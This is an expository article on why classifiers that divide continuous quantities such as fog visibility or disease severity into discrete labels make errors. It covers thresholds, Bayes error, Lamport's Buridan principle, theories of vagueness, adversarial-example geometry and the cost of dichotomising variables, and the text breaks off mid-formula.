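# Failure modes of classifiers that sort continuous phenomena into discrete labels

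## How a classifier turns a continuous quantity into a label

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts email into two folders, a diagnostic program reads a brain scan and returns a stage of disease, and a moderation system allows or blocks a request. Sometimes the labels match existing kinds, such as mushroom species, but often they divide something that varies continuously. Disease worsens and sleep deepens by degrees, a request can be slightly or very harmful, and a machine may have written a tenth of an essay or nine tenths of it. People ask for a label anyway because a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient, and an examiner has to decide whether to pass an essay.

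Some misclassifications occur because the classifier reduces a continuous quantity to a label. Others have causes, such as a dirty lens or a badly trained model, that would matter just as much if the phenomenon fell into distinct categories. An engineer who confuses the two may collect more data to fix an error that the data didn't cause, or accept an error as inevitable when a better camera would remove it.

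### From input to score to label

A classifier's input is the information it receives about a case, such as pixels, sensor readings or words. The classifier computes a numerical score from this input, and in most systems the score is a probability or converts easily into one. A rule then assigns the label by comparing the score with a threshold, the value at which the output changes from one label to another. The inputs at which the label changes form the decision boundary.

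Wolfram's *Classification*, a textbook chapter, trains a classifier on six vehicles, each with a weight in tons and the label "car" or "truck". The classifier gives a 2.7-ton vehicle about a 60% chance of being a car, and its label switches to "truck" near 2.76 tons. That weight is the decision boundary, which is a point on a line because the input is a single number. For a photograph, the boundary is a surface in a space with one dimension per pixel, which is too many dimensions to draw.

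Converting a score into a label discards information. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page of its machine-learning course, uses the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.51 and 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, where nothing shows that one barely passed and the other was almost certainly spam. At 0.95, only the second goes there. The list of labels also limits what the classifier can output. Class probabilities add up to 1, as Wolfram notes, so the vehicle classifier always returns either "car" or "truck", never "neither" or "both", and it labels the weight of a motorcycle "car".

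When there are two categories, one is conventionally called positive (usually the one the user is looking for) and the other negative. A false positive is a negative case that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative is the reverse. In DS100's *From Probabilities to Classification*, a page of a data-science textbook, a classifier estimates from a tree's diameter whether the tree has fallen. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels 506 of 659 trees correctly, 49 standing trees as fallen (false positives), and 104 fallen trees as standing (false negatives). A higher threshold would generally produce fewer false positives and more false negatives, so the choice of threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

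Counting a classifier's errors requires a correct label for each case. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes a case's true class from its recorded class, since labellers can make mistakes. It also assumes that every input has exactly one true class. That assumption is harmless when the question is whether a tree has fallen, but for something that varies by degree, it holds only once somebody has fixed a cut point, the value of the underlying quantity at which one category ends and the next begins. A cut point is easy to confuse with a threshold, which is a setting of the classifier. Moving the threshold changes the classifier's output but not which cases are truly positive, because the cut point is part of the category's definition and would exist even if nobody had built a classifier.

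A classifier is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% are positive. The handwritten-digit recogniser in Wolfram's chapter is underconfident, since its answers at 70% are right 99% of the time. A classifier can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, a weather service that gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

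### Fog in three words

Visibility in fog is a continuous quantity that classifiers divide into discrete categories. Water droplets gradually remove light from a beam, and the World Meteorological Organization's guidance chapter *Measurement of Visibility* expresses this loss as a distance. Its standard measure, the meteorological optical range, is the length of air that reduces a beam to 5% of its original strength. If the air removes light at a rate of σ per metre, the range is ln(1/0.05)/σ, or roughly 3/σ. As fog thickens, σ rises and the range shrinks smoothly, from tens of kilometres to a few metres.

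Suppose a roadside camera has to report visibility as "clear", "hazy" or "obscured", with cut points at 1,000 and 180 metres. Both numbers are existing thresholds for fog. According to the Met Office's *What is the difference between mist, fog and haze?*, fog means visibility below 1,000 metres by international agreement, particularly for aviation, but generally means less than 180 metres in forecasts for the British public. (Meteorologists keep "haze" for dry particles, so the camera uses the word in its everyday sense.) The camera should report "clear" at 1,010 metres and "hazy" at 990, though no driver could tell the difference. It should also report "hazy" at 200 metres, though the difference between 200 and 990 metres matters to a driver. These reports are all correct under the cut points, so a perfect instrument would have the same two problems.

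Other users divide visibility at different thresholds. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a camera system for cars with three classes: up to 50 metres, 50 to 150 metres, and above 150 metres. Air with a visibility of 170 metres is in the system's highest class but counts as fog in a British public forecast.

Visibility in metres also depends on a convention. WMO's figure corresponds to the distance at which a dark object's contrast with the horizon has dropped to 5%. Koschmieder proposed 2% in 1924, and others have proposed values from 0.77% to 20%. With Koschmieder's figure the visibility is 3.9/σ instead of 3/σ, so a visibility of 800 metres on the WMO definition becomes about 1,045 metres on his. The camera's correct report for the same air then changes from "hazy" to "clear".

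*FujiView* (Bible, Hasnaeen and Qi, 2026) presents a classifier for tourists who want to see Mount Fuji. It describes visibility as a continuum, but its training images, taken from webcams, were labelled by hand as perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured. The classifier got 96% of the obscured images right and 82% of the perfect ones, but only 70–72% of the clear and cloudy ones. It confused clear and cloudy more often than any other pair, which *FujiView* attributes to the "subjective boundary" between a few clouds and mostly cloudy. We would expect this pattern if errors cluster around cut points, but two other factors could also contribute to it. Obscured images dominate the data, which favours that class, and each middle category has two neighbours it can be confused with, while each outer category has one.

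A model's confidence can also stay high when visibility is poor. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small vision-language models (systems that answer questions about images) to pick the name of a marked object from four options. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, four of the models were right about 25% of the time, no better than chance. Their average internal confidence, the probability each model gave its own answer, was still between 68% and 84%, whereas well-calibrated confidence would have fallen to about 25%. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, but its confidence did fall along with its accuracy. The models were small and the fog was synthetic, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems, but they show that a high probability can be unreliable when nobody has checked it against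 how often the model is right.

### Seven sources of error that good data leave in place

Suppose that a developer has plenty of training data, that nobody made a slip in recording them, and that they represent the cases the developer had in mind. Errors can still come from any of the following:

- The measurement is noisy: an instrument's reading differs from the quantity itself, and for visibility, according to WMO, the error grows in proportion to the distance.
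- The input lacks information on which the category depends; as DS100 points out, trees of the same diameter include both fallen and standing ones.
- The standard is vague, so competent judges who look at the same sky disagree about whether it counts as clear or cloudy.
- The list contains a badly drawn category or lacks one that it needs, as the vehicle classifier lacks a word for motorcycles.
- The model learned the wrong rule, either because the right one lies outside the family of rules it can represent or because training stopped short of it; Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, call these model-form error and optimization error.
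- The environment changed after training, for instance because somebody replaced the camera.
- Somebody set the threshold badly: *Measuring Visibility using Atmospheric Transmission and Digital Surface Model* (2015) separates hazy from non-hazy parts of an image at a transmission of 0.75, a value which its authors picked heuristically and which, they concede, has a major impact on the results.

Researchers usually group such sources of uncertainty into fewer categories. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses two, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when two cases with identical inputs can belong to different classes. Epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones, whether it comes from modelling assumptions, a training set that is too small or unrepresentative, or a change in the environment.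 *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues from a statistician's view that the sources are too varied to always fit these two categories. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) lists five sources: the training data, the ambiguity of the inputs, the choice of model, the fitting of its parameters, and measurement error in new inputs. This scheme takes the set of classes as given, so it has no separate entry for a vague standard or a badly drawn category, which is a serious omission for phenomena that vary by degree.

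The same error can have several sources. *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts people into cognitively normal, mildly impaired and demented with Alzheimer's disease. The paper attributes most of the remaining error to the "artificial sharpness" of the boundary between the first two groups, and proposes a continuous severity score as the remedy. It also attributes some of the difficulty with the middle group to missing information, because a single visit provides little signal, and suggests using measurements from repeated visits.

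### A worked example with one source of error

The simplest classifier of a continuous quantity compares it with a fixed limit and needs no training. Bilson and colleagues describe how a laboratory measures the mercury concentration in a water sample, compares it with such a limit, and states the probability that the sample conforms. An artificial example of the same form shows the arithmetic of misclassification.

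Suppose the severity x of some condition follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A case is truly positive when x is above 0, an exact cut point that makes half of all cases positive. The classifier receives only a reading z, which is x plus noise. The noise is independent of x and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s = 0.5. Noisy measurement is the only one of the seven sources of error present in this example.

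Severities near 0 are more common than extreme ones, so a reading of 2 comes more often from a lower severity that noise pushed up than from a higher one that noise pushed down. The best estimate of the severity x is therefore closer to 0 than the reading z is. For normal distributions, the severity given z is exactly normal, with mean z/(1+s²) and standard deviation s/√(1+s²). With s = 0.5, these are 0.8z and about 0.447.

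The probability that the case is positive depends on how far that mean lies above 0, counted in standard deviations. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) about 84% and Φ(2) about 98%. Then

P(positive given z) = Φ( z / (s√(1+s²)) ),

and with s = 0.5 the denominator is 0.559. A reading of 0.1 gives Φ(0.18), and a reading of 2 gives Φ(3.58).

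| Reading z | Best estimate of x | Probability of positive | Label at a threshold of 50% | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 57% | positive | 43% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 99.98% | positive | 0.02% |

The classifier gives both cases the same label, but that label is wrong for 43 in 100 cases with the first reading and about 2 in 10,000 with the second. These probabilities follow from the true distributions and match the frequencies exactly, so the errors don't come from poor calibration. No program could do better with the same reading. Patrone and Kearsley call this chance of error the pointwise irreducible uncertainty, and define it as 1 minus the largest class probability at a given input. *Classification testing* (2026) contains a related proof for a rule that sorts noisy estimates into three regions. It shows that when the true value lies inside the central region,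 misclassification becomes more likely the closer that value is to the region's edge.

Readings near 0 are common in the example because the bell curve is highest there. Averaged over all readings, the irreducible uncertainty is about 15%. This is the example's Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach using only z.

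## Which errors no classifier can avoid

Sorting a continuous quantity into categories guarantees that two nearly identical cases will sometimes get different labels. This can be unfair, but it does not by itself make either label wrong. The 15% error rate in the worked example comes from noise in the reading, and without that noise there would be no errors. People who argue that classifiers must fail often confuse different treatment of similar cases with error. They also borrow from separate debates about whether a machine can always decide in time, whether vague words have right answers in borderline cases, and whether almost every input in high-dimensional data is close to one that is misclassified.

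### A sharp cut with no errors

In many countries a person becomes an adult on turning 18. Although age is continuous, a program that compares an accurate birth date with today's date labels everybody correctly, including people who turned 18 today or will tomorrow, however many of them there are. Lawmakers have to decide when people born on 29 February come of age, but the program can then follow that rule.

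The program succeeds because its input determines the class. According to Patrone and Kearsley, some classifier can label every case correctly if no input can come from more than one class. Rounding the input causes no errors as long as no rounded value includes cases from both sides of the cutoff. A birth date gives age rounded to the day, and the legal cutoff also falls between one day and the next. But if the program receives only the year of birth, it has to give the same label to everyone who turns 18 this year. On 1 July, roughly half of them have already turned 18, so the program is wrong about roughly half of them whichever label it gives. These errors come from the missing month and day, since the legal cutoff has not changed.

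### The error that noise forces

If a share p of the cases with a given input are positive, the irreducible uncertainty at that input is the smaller of p and 1 − p, written min(p, 1 − p). Averaging this over all inputs, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones, gives the Bayes error:

Bayes error = mean of min(p, 1 − p).

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) base their estimates on this formula in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* No term in the formula depends on the classifier, so a larger model or more training data cannot lower the result. More informative inputs or a population with fewer doubtful cases can lower it.

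The Bayes error is zero when the input separates the classes completely. Ishida and colleagues expect it to be low for most natural images, and cite a network that misclassified only 0.21% of the test images in a standard set of handwritten digits. They expect it to be higher for medical images, because even trained technologists can disagree about the right label. Estimating the Bayes error from real data is a separate problem, which belongs with training and scoring. If a model has a lower test error than the Bayes error, its developers have probably tuned it to the test set.

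No estimate is necessary in the worked example, because every distribution is known. The reading is z = x + s·e, where e is the noise rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The probability of "positive" exceeds 50% exactly when z is above 0, so the best classifier puts its threshold there. It makes an error whenever x and z have opposite signs.

To find how often that happens, plot each case as a point, with x on the horizontal axis and e on the vertical. Since x and e are independent standard normal variables, the cloud of points looks the same in every direction from the origin. The share of cases in a wedge with its tip at the origin is therefore the wedge's angle divided by a full turn, 2π. The line x = 0 separates the truly positive cases from the negative ones, while the line x + s·e = 0 separates the positive readings from the negative ones. The angle between the lines is arctan(s).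 The misclassified cases fill the two opposite wedges between them, which take up 2·arctan(s) out of 2π, so

Bayes error = arctan(s) / π.

| Noise s | arctan(s), in radians | Bayes error | Wrong labels per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.464 | 14.8% | 148 |
| 1 | 0.785 | 25% | 250 |

For small s the error is close to s/π, so halving the noise roughly halves the error. An error of 1% requires s to be about 0.031. If the noise in repeated readings is independent, averaging n readings divides s by √n, so a clinic that starts from s = 0.5 would have to average about 250 readings per patient to reach 1%.

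The continuum contributes to this error because it puts cases right beside the cut point. With s = 0.5, cases whose severity lies within 0.5 of the cut make up 38% of the population and account for about 83% of the errors. If half of all patients instead had a severity of exactly −1 and the other half exactly +1, the mean and standard deviation of severity would still be 0 and 1, but the same noise would cause an error in only Φ(−2), or 2.3%, of cases. Most of the noise would be too small to move a case across the gap between the two groups. The bell curve has no gap, so even a tiny amount of noise pushes some cases across the cut.

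### Neighbouring cases with different labels

A function is continuous if small enough changes to its input make only small changes to its output. Labels such as "clear" and "hazy" are either the same or different, with no small changes between them, so a continuous classifier would have to keep its label under every sufficiently small change to its input. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that only a classifier that gives every input the same label can do this.

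The proof relies on the inputs forming a connected space, which is one that cannot be divided into two or more separate open sets. (A set is open if each of its points has some room around it that also belongs to the set.) If a classifier were continuous, the inputs with any given label would form an open set. With two or more labels in use, these sets would divide the space, so it could not be connected. For example, if visibility rises from 500 metres to 2,000 in steps as small as you like, the camera's label starts as "hazy" and ends as "clear", so it has to change between some step and the next.

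Zhou and colleagues also allow a classifier to return several labels at once. In their example, inputs run from −1 to 1, with one label up to 0 and another above it. The tightest version that resists small perturbations returns both labels at exactly 0 and a single label everywhere else. They prove that any robust version of a non-constant classifier must return more than one label for some input. In principle, this need only happen on the boundary, which usually has no volume. But nobody has a general method for computing the tightest version, so practical versions may return several labels over a wider region. Replacing the double label with a separate "don't know" label creates two jumps instead of one, at the edges of the "don't know" region.

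A jump between labels is correct if it falls at the cut point. Someone who turns 18 the day after an election has reason to feel unfairly treated, but a program that labels them a minor on election day has not made an error. The jump causes errors when it is in the wrong place or when noise puts equal cases on opposite sides of it. In the worked example, two patients with a severity of 0.1 may produce readings of −0.2 and 0.4. The classifier labels the first negative and the second positive, and the negative label is wrong.

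The two problems have different remedies. A better instrument would correct the patient's label but would not help the disappointed voter. Lowering the voting age would help that voter but disappoint somebody slightly younger. Making less depend on the label does reduce the hardship. For example, a government can withdraw a benefit gradually as income rises instead of stopping it at a limit.

A classifier can also draw labels at random, so that the chance of a positive label rises smoothly with the reading. Patrone and Kearsley discuss classifiers of this kind, which add randomness to match a class that the input does not determine. But two cases with identical readings can then get different labels, and the classifier makes more errors. At a reading of 0.1, where 57% of cases are positive, always answering "positive" is wrong 43% of the time, while answering "positive" at random in 57% of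 cases is wrong 2 × 0.57 × 0.43 of the time, or 49%.

### Decisions that take too long

A classifier that jumps perfectly from one label to another may also be impossible to build. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can guarantee a discrete decision about a continuous input by a fixed deadline. The title refers to an old puzzle about an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

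Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, the ass starts at x, and A_t(x) is its position after time t. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. The essential assumption is that the ass obeys continuous physical laws, so A_t(x) varies continuously with x. A continuous function that equals 0 at one end and 1 at the other takes every value in between, so for some range of starting points the ass is still between the bales at time t. This holds for every t, including times long enough for the ass to starve. Lamport applies the same argument to a driver who must decide whether to cross a railway line before a train arrives, and for some arrival times the car is left on the track.

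*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017), a formal proof that he wrote with the mathematician Richard Palais and that first circulated in 1976, applies the same idea to decision-making devices in general. It shows that a device's output changes continuously with its input, and that a gradual path leads from any possible input to any other. The outputs along such a path must also change gradually. But outputs in which the device has decided by a given time cannot change gradually from one decision to another, so some inputs must leave it undecided at that time.

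Lamport argues that a rule to stop whenever he is unsure doesn't solve the driver's problem, because deciding whether he is unsure is another discrete decision about a continuous input. Noise doesn't guarantee a decision either. It keeps anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but if the ball's position is random to begin with, vibrations are as likely to hold it up as to knock it off. Similarly, noise can prevent anyone from starving the ass on purpose, but doesn't rule out its starving by accident.

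The argument depends on an assumption of continuity, which no experiment of finite precision can confirm. Lamport is less certain that the principle holds in quantum mechanics than in classical physics. He examines one apparent counterexample, a device that reads the spin of an electron, and finds that the electron can miss both detectors. For practical purposes, he concludes only that a decision may occasionally take far longer than anyone expected.

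He suspects that perception has the same limit, since perceiving something means identifying it as a chair, a table or a dog from a pattern of light that varies continuously. Two psychological models of reaction time that he mentions predict that decisions take longer and longer as a stimulus approaches the point where the right answer changes. But when psychologists fitted curves to the data, they assumed that decision time had an upper limit.

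Computer engineers face this problem when a computer repeatedly checks whether an outside device has signalled for attention, because the signal may arrive in the middle of a check. If 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", a wire may then carry 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as "yes" and others as "no". The usual remedy is to wait longer before using the answer. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that the output is still undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed. If each extra nanosecond cut that chance to a tenth, ten extra nanoseconds would cut it by a factor of ten billion. Engineers allow enough time to make this failure much rarer than other hardware failures. The inputs that cause the longest delays still exist, and a test circuit that searches for them can make a device that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

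Lamport's principle concerns deadlines and implies nothing about correctness. In the computer's case, either answer would be acceptable, but the computer may not produce one in time. A roadside camera that always reports "clear" never misses a deadline but is wrong whenever there is fog, while a camera with unlimited time could in principle always be right. The principle hardly matters for classifiers that run as software, because the sensor has already rounded the input to one of finitely many values, and a comparison between two stored numbers always finishes. Indecision can still arise while the sensor converts a continuous signal into digits, but the engineers' remedy of allowing extra time applies there.

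### When the standard is vague

The categories so far have all had cut points. The everyday word "clear" has none that anybody could point to, and this leads to an ancient puzzle, the sorites (from the Greek for "heap"):

1. Air with a visibility of 10,000 metres is clear.
2. If air with a visibility of n metres is clear, so is air with a visibility of n − 1 metres.
3. Therefore air with a visibility of 5 metres is clear.

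Applying the second premise 9,995 times gives the conclusion. Both premises sound true, but the conclusion is false, because a visibility of 5 metres is thick fog. The puzzle does not arise for the roadside camera's official categories, because under those the second premise is false when n is 1,000. For the everyday word, philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and so about whether a label on a borderline case can be a mistake.

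On the epistemic view, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, "clear" has an exact cut point, set by how people use the word, but nobody can find out where it is. The second premise is false at that point. A borderline label is right or wrong like any other, and when two competent judges disagree, one is mistaken. This view keeps ordinary logic and fits the usual assumption in machine learning that every case has one true class. Its critics find it hard to believe that loose everyday usage could put the cut point at 1,342 metres rather than 1,341.

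Supervaluationists, following work by Kit Fine in the 1970s, hold that usage allows a range of cut points. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable cut point, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Calling borderline air "clear" is thus neither correct nor incorrect. The second premise is false because it fails somewhere on each acceptable cut point. Awkwardly, "there is a smallest visibility that counts as clear" is true, although it is not true of any particular visibility that it is the smallest.

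On degree theories, truth varies continuously from 0 to 1. "This air is clear" may be true to degree 0.6, which would make the label "clear" mostly right and the label "not clear" mostly wrong. Each step in the sorites is almost wholly true, but the small shortfalls add up over thousands of steps. Critics object that a degree of exactly 0.617 is no less arbitrary than a cut point at exactly 1,342 metres. A degree of truth is different from a probability. Someone who gives a 60% probability that the air is clear may become certain after learning more, but learning more about air that is clear to degree 0.6 does not change that degree.

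To quantify the disagreement, we remove the noise from the worked example, so that the classifier receives the severity x exactly, and keep its threshold at 0. We make the standard vague instead by accepting any cut point from −0.25 to 0.25. The width of this range is invented, and the range contains 19.7% of all cases. For the epistemic view, we assume that the hidden cut point lies somewhere in the range. For the degree theory, we assume that the truth of "positive" rises evenly from 0 to 1 across it.

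| Theory | Can a borderline label be wrong? | Error rate of the noiseless classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Yes, but nobody can tell when | A single unknown number from 0% to 9.9% |
| Supervaluationist | No, and it cannot be right either | No single number, though "at most 9.9%" is true |
| Degree | Partly, whichever label it is | Labels fall short of full truth by 5.0% on average |

Only the degree theory implies that reducing cases to labels itself sacrifices accuracy. On that theory, even a classifier with perfect information, if limited to two labels, has no wholly true label for nearly a fifth of the cases. Supervaluationists and degree theorists face a further difficulty, since it is no clearer where the borderline region begins than where "clear" ends. An institution can avoid these problems by stipulating a cut point, as meteorologists did for fog. Its labels are then right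 or wrong by definition, even if the definition is poor.

### Errors close to almost every input

In the worked example, the input is a single number and most errors occur near the cut point. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and several theorems show that almost every input of this kind is close to one that the classifier gets wrong. These theorems grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly, often invisibly, to change the label the classifier assigns.

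On the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, about 95% of the area lies within 0.09 of the equator, so a decision boundary along the equator runs close to nearly every point. Moving or bending the boundary does not help much because, by the isoperimetric inequality, the half-sphere has the fewest points close to it of all regions covering half the sphere.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applies this to an artificial task in which a classifier must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 around it. If a model of any design misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With 500 dimensions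 and an error rate of 1%, this limit is 0.10, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Raising the limit to 0.2 would require an error rate of about 4 in a million.

One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a deliberate search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The theorem, however, assumes that some errors exist. A simpler network whose structure suited the task learned a perfect rule from about 50 million training points. When trained on only a million points, the same network made errors too rare to appear in random testing.

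Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result for images, which they treat as points in a cube with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier labels every point in the cube and that the class in question receives at most half of it. They also assume that the density of that class's images nowhere exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that the images are spread evenly over the whole cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

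1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. For a small colour image made of 3,072 numbers, a distance of 1 can mean changing each number by less than 2% of its range.

But images with U = 1 are pure static. If every number is random but stays in the lower half of its range, U is 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, which is enough to change every number by a third of its range. Photographs are far more concentrated than that. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that real images may lie on thin surfaces where U is infinite, though they argue that adding a little noise makes the theorem relevant again. They also compared two tasks with inputs of almost the same size. Classifiers of varied colour photographs were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged handwritten digits, which they attribute partly to the greater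 concentration of the digits. They conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

For continuous phenomena, a change of label between nearby inputs may be correct. The roadside camera, for instance, should change its label between 1,005 metres and 995. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates theorems in which any nearby change of label counts as a failure from theorems that require the nearby input to be truly mislabelled, and places the result of Shafahi and colleagues in the first group. Theorems in that group establish a jump between labels, which every classifier has, and the jump is an error only if the true category stayed the same.

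Small changes to a photograph's pixels seldom fool people, which suggests that errors near most inputs are not inevitable. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) explain this conflict by how the data are distributed. They prove that a robust classifier, one that is rarely wrong even after a perturbation of size ε, can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its cases in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Small regions are not enough, since two classes might occupy the same one, but a robust classifier does exist if the regions are also well separated. The paper constructs data of this kind on a sphere, for which a flat decision boundary is robust and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing.

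Categories cut from a continuum are never fully separated, because cases just on either side of the cut point are close together. Pal and colleagues' theorem allows for some such overlap and adds the share of cases affected to the error rate. That share can be small. In the worked example without noise, an attacker who can shift each reading by 0.05 can change the label of only the 4% of cases that lie within 0.05 of the cut point. Vulnerability near the cut point is therefore unavoidable, but a severe case need not be easy to pass off as a mild one.

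*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) supports this reading. It used samples to estimate how strong the geometric effect is in real datasets, and concluded that the effect is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. More robust classifiers may therefore be possible.

People are less robust than the objection assumes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that perturbations designed for neural networks also pushed hurried viewers towards the attacker's chosen category. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), viewers saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine kinds of animal. Perturbations designed with ordinary networks had little effect on their answers. Perturbations designed with networks trained to resist small attacks changed about 90% of answers when they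 were ten times as large as those used in the training. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues that no vision system can withstand every small change. It adds that a system modelled on human vision shouldn't, because a faint line drawing over a photograph is a small change that carries meaning, although a viewer who reports the drawing has noticed something that is there.

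*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tested four image classifiers trained to resist small perturbations, using 1,008 images generated so that two of the four confidently disagreed on each. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the images designed to set it against another classifier, each classifier predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants predicted them about 86% of the time. The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because on every image one of the two matched the viewer and the other did not. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants.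 If geometry alone caused these errors, people looking at the same images should have done no better.

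## Choosing the categories and where to cut

The roadside camera and the severity test had categories that were already fixed. A designer starting from nothing first has to decide whether to divide the quantity at all. If so, the designer has to choose how many classes to use, where to put the cut points, and whether to add a class for mixed cases or for cases that fit no other class. A bad choice does damage even if the classifier later gets every label right.

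### The price of two groups

Clinical researchers often turn a measurement such as blood pressure into "high" and "low" before they analyse it. Altman and Royston (2006) report in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that splitting a variable at its median reduces statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) by as much as discarding a third of the data.

A short calculation gives roughly that figure. Take the severity x from the worked example, which follows a standard normal distribution, and suppose that some outcome, such as days in hospital, rises in a straight line with x apart from unrelated scatter. Call their correlation r. Now replace x with a label that is +1 above the median and −1 below it. Both x and the label have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the correlation between them is the average of their product, which is the average distance of x from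 0. For a standard normal distribution that is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The label is related to the outcome only through x, so

correlation of label with outcome = √(2/π) · r ≈ 0.80r.

The number of patients a study needs to detect a weak correlation is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation. The split multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), whose square is about 0.64. It therefore discards about 36% of the information, and a study that uses the labels needs 57% more patients to make up for it.

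Measurement noise adds to this. With s = 0.5, the reading in the worked example accounts for 80% of the variance in severity, and the label for only 51%. The error in estimating a patient's severity has a standard deviation of 0.45 when the reading is known and 0.70 when only the label is.

Altman and Royston cite a paper they wrote with Willi Sauerbrei on primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. A model of the patients' prognosis explained 31% more of the variability when it used the blood pigment bilirubin as a continuous variable than when it used bilirubin split at the median. Altman and Royston also warn that splitting a variable into two groups conceals any curve in its relationship with the outcome. For instance, if very low and very high values are equally dangerous, the low and high halves can have the same average risk, so comparing them doesn't reveal the danger.

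The practice remains common. Erik's blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* summarises a study he did with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials. Two-thirds of the trials had a binary outcome. Those trials had more patients on average but still had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results, so the extra patients did not make up for the missing information. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since outcomes such as death are binary to begin with.

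Some values of a quantity can also form a real category. Many patients in an epilepsy trial may have no seizures, and Erik allows that a separate process can produce these zeros. In that case, it makes sense to analyse first who has seizures and then how many they have.

### Cutting last

Defenders of early splitting reply that decisions are binary anyway, because a doctor either treats a patient or doesn't. A commenter on Erik's post answered that a track coach also either picks a runner for the Olympics or doesn't, but wouldn't want a stopwatch that showed only "fast" and "slow".

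The worked example shows how much accuracy a clinic can lose by keeping only labels. Suppose it takes two independent readings from each patient. If it averages them and compares the average with 0, the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.354 and the error rate from 14.8% to 10.8%. If it instead labels each reading and keeps only the labels, the second reading doesn't help, and the overall error rate stays at exactly 14.8%. When the labels disagree, the patient is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the clinic has to guess.

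Another commenter describes a blood test for acute pancreatitis that measures the enzyme lipase, with a cut-off of 300 units. A result above the cut-off is about nine times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If a patient had a 20% chance of the disease before the test, a positive result raises it to 69%. But the factor of nine is an average over all results above 300. The commenter points out that at 301 the factor is close to 1, so the patient's chance has hardly changed, while at 3,000 the factor is much higher. A doctor who sees only "positive" cannot distinguish a patient at 301 from one at 3,000.

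Labels help with communication. A third commenter recalls a development economist who agreed that continuous outcomes were more informative but said that policymakers only paid attention to effects on familiar cut-offs, such as those for low birth weight and malnutrition. That is a good reason to publish a label, but a system can still store the underlying score, combine it with later evidence, and apply a cut-off when someone has to act. A roadside camera that recorded visibility in metres could serve both an airport and local drivers, who use different definitions of fog.

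### How many classes

If the output has to be a category, more classes preserve more detail but also put more cases close to a cut. Take a quantity that is spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, and an instrument whose error is equally likely to be anything from −5 to +5. A case whose distance d from a cut point is less than 5 lands on the wrong side with probability (5 − d)/10. Adding this up over both sides gives 2.5 units of the scale, so each cut puts 2.5% of all cases into the wrong class. With k equal classes there are k − 1 cuts, and therefore

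share of cases in the wrong class = 2.5% × (k − 1).

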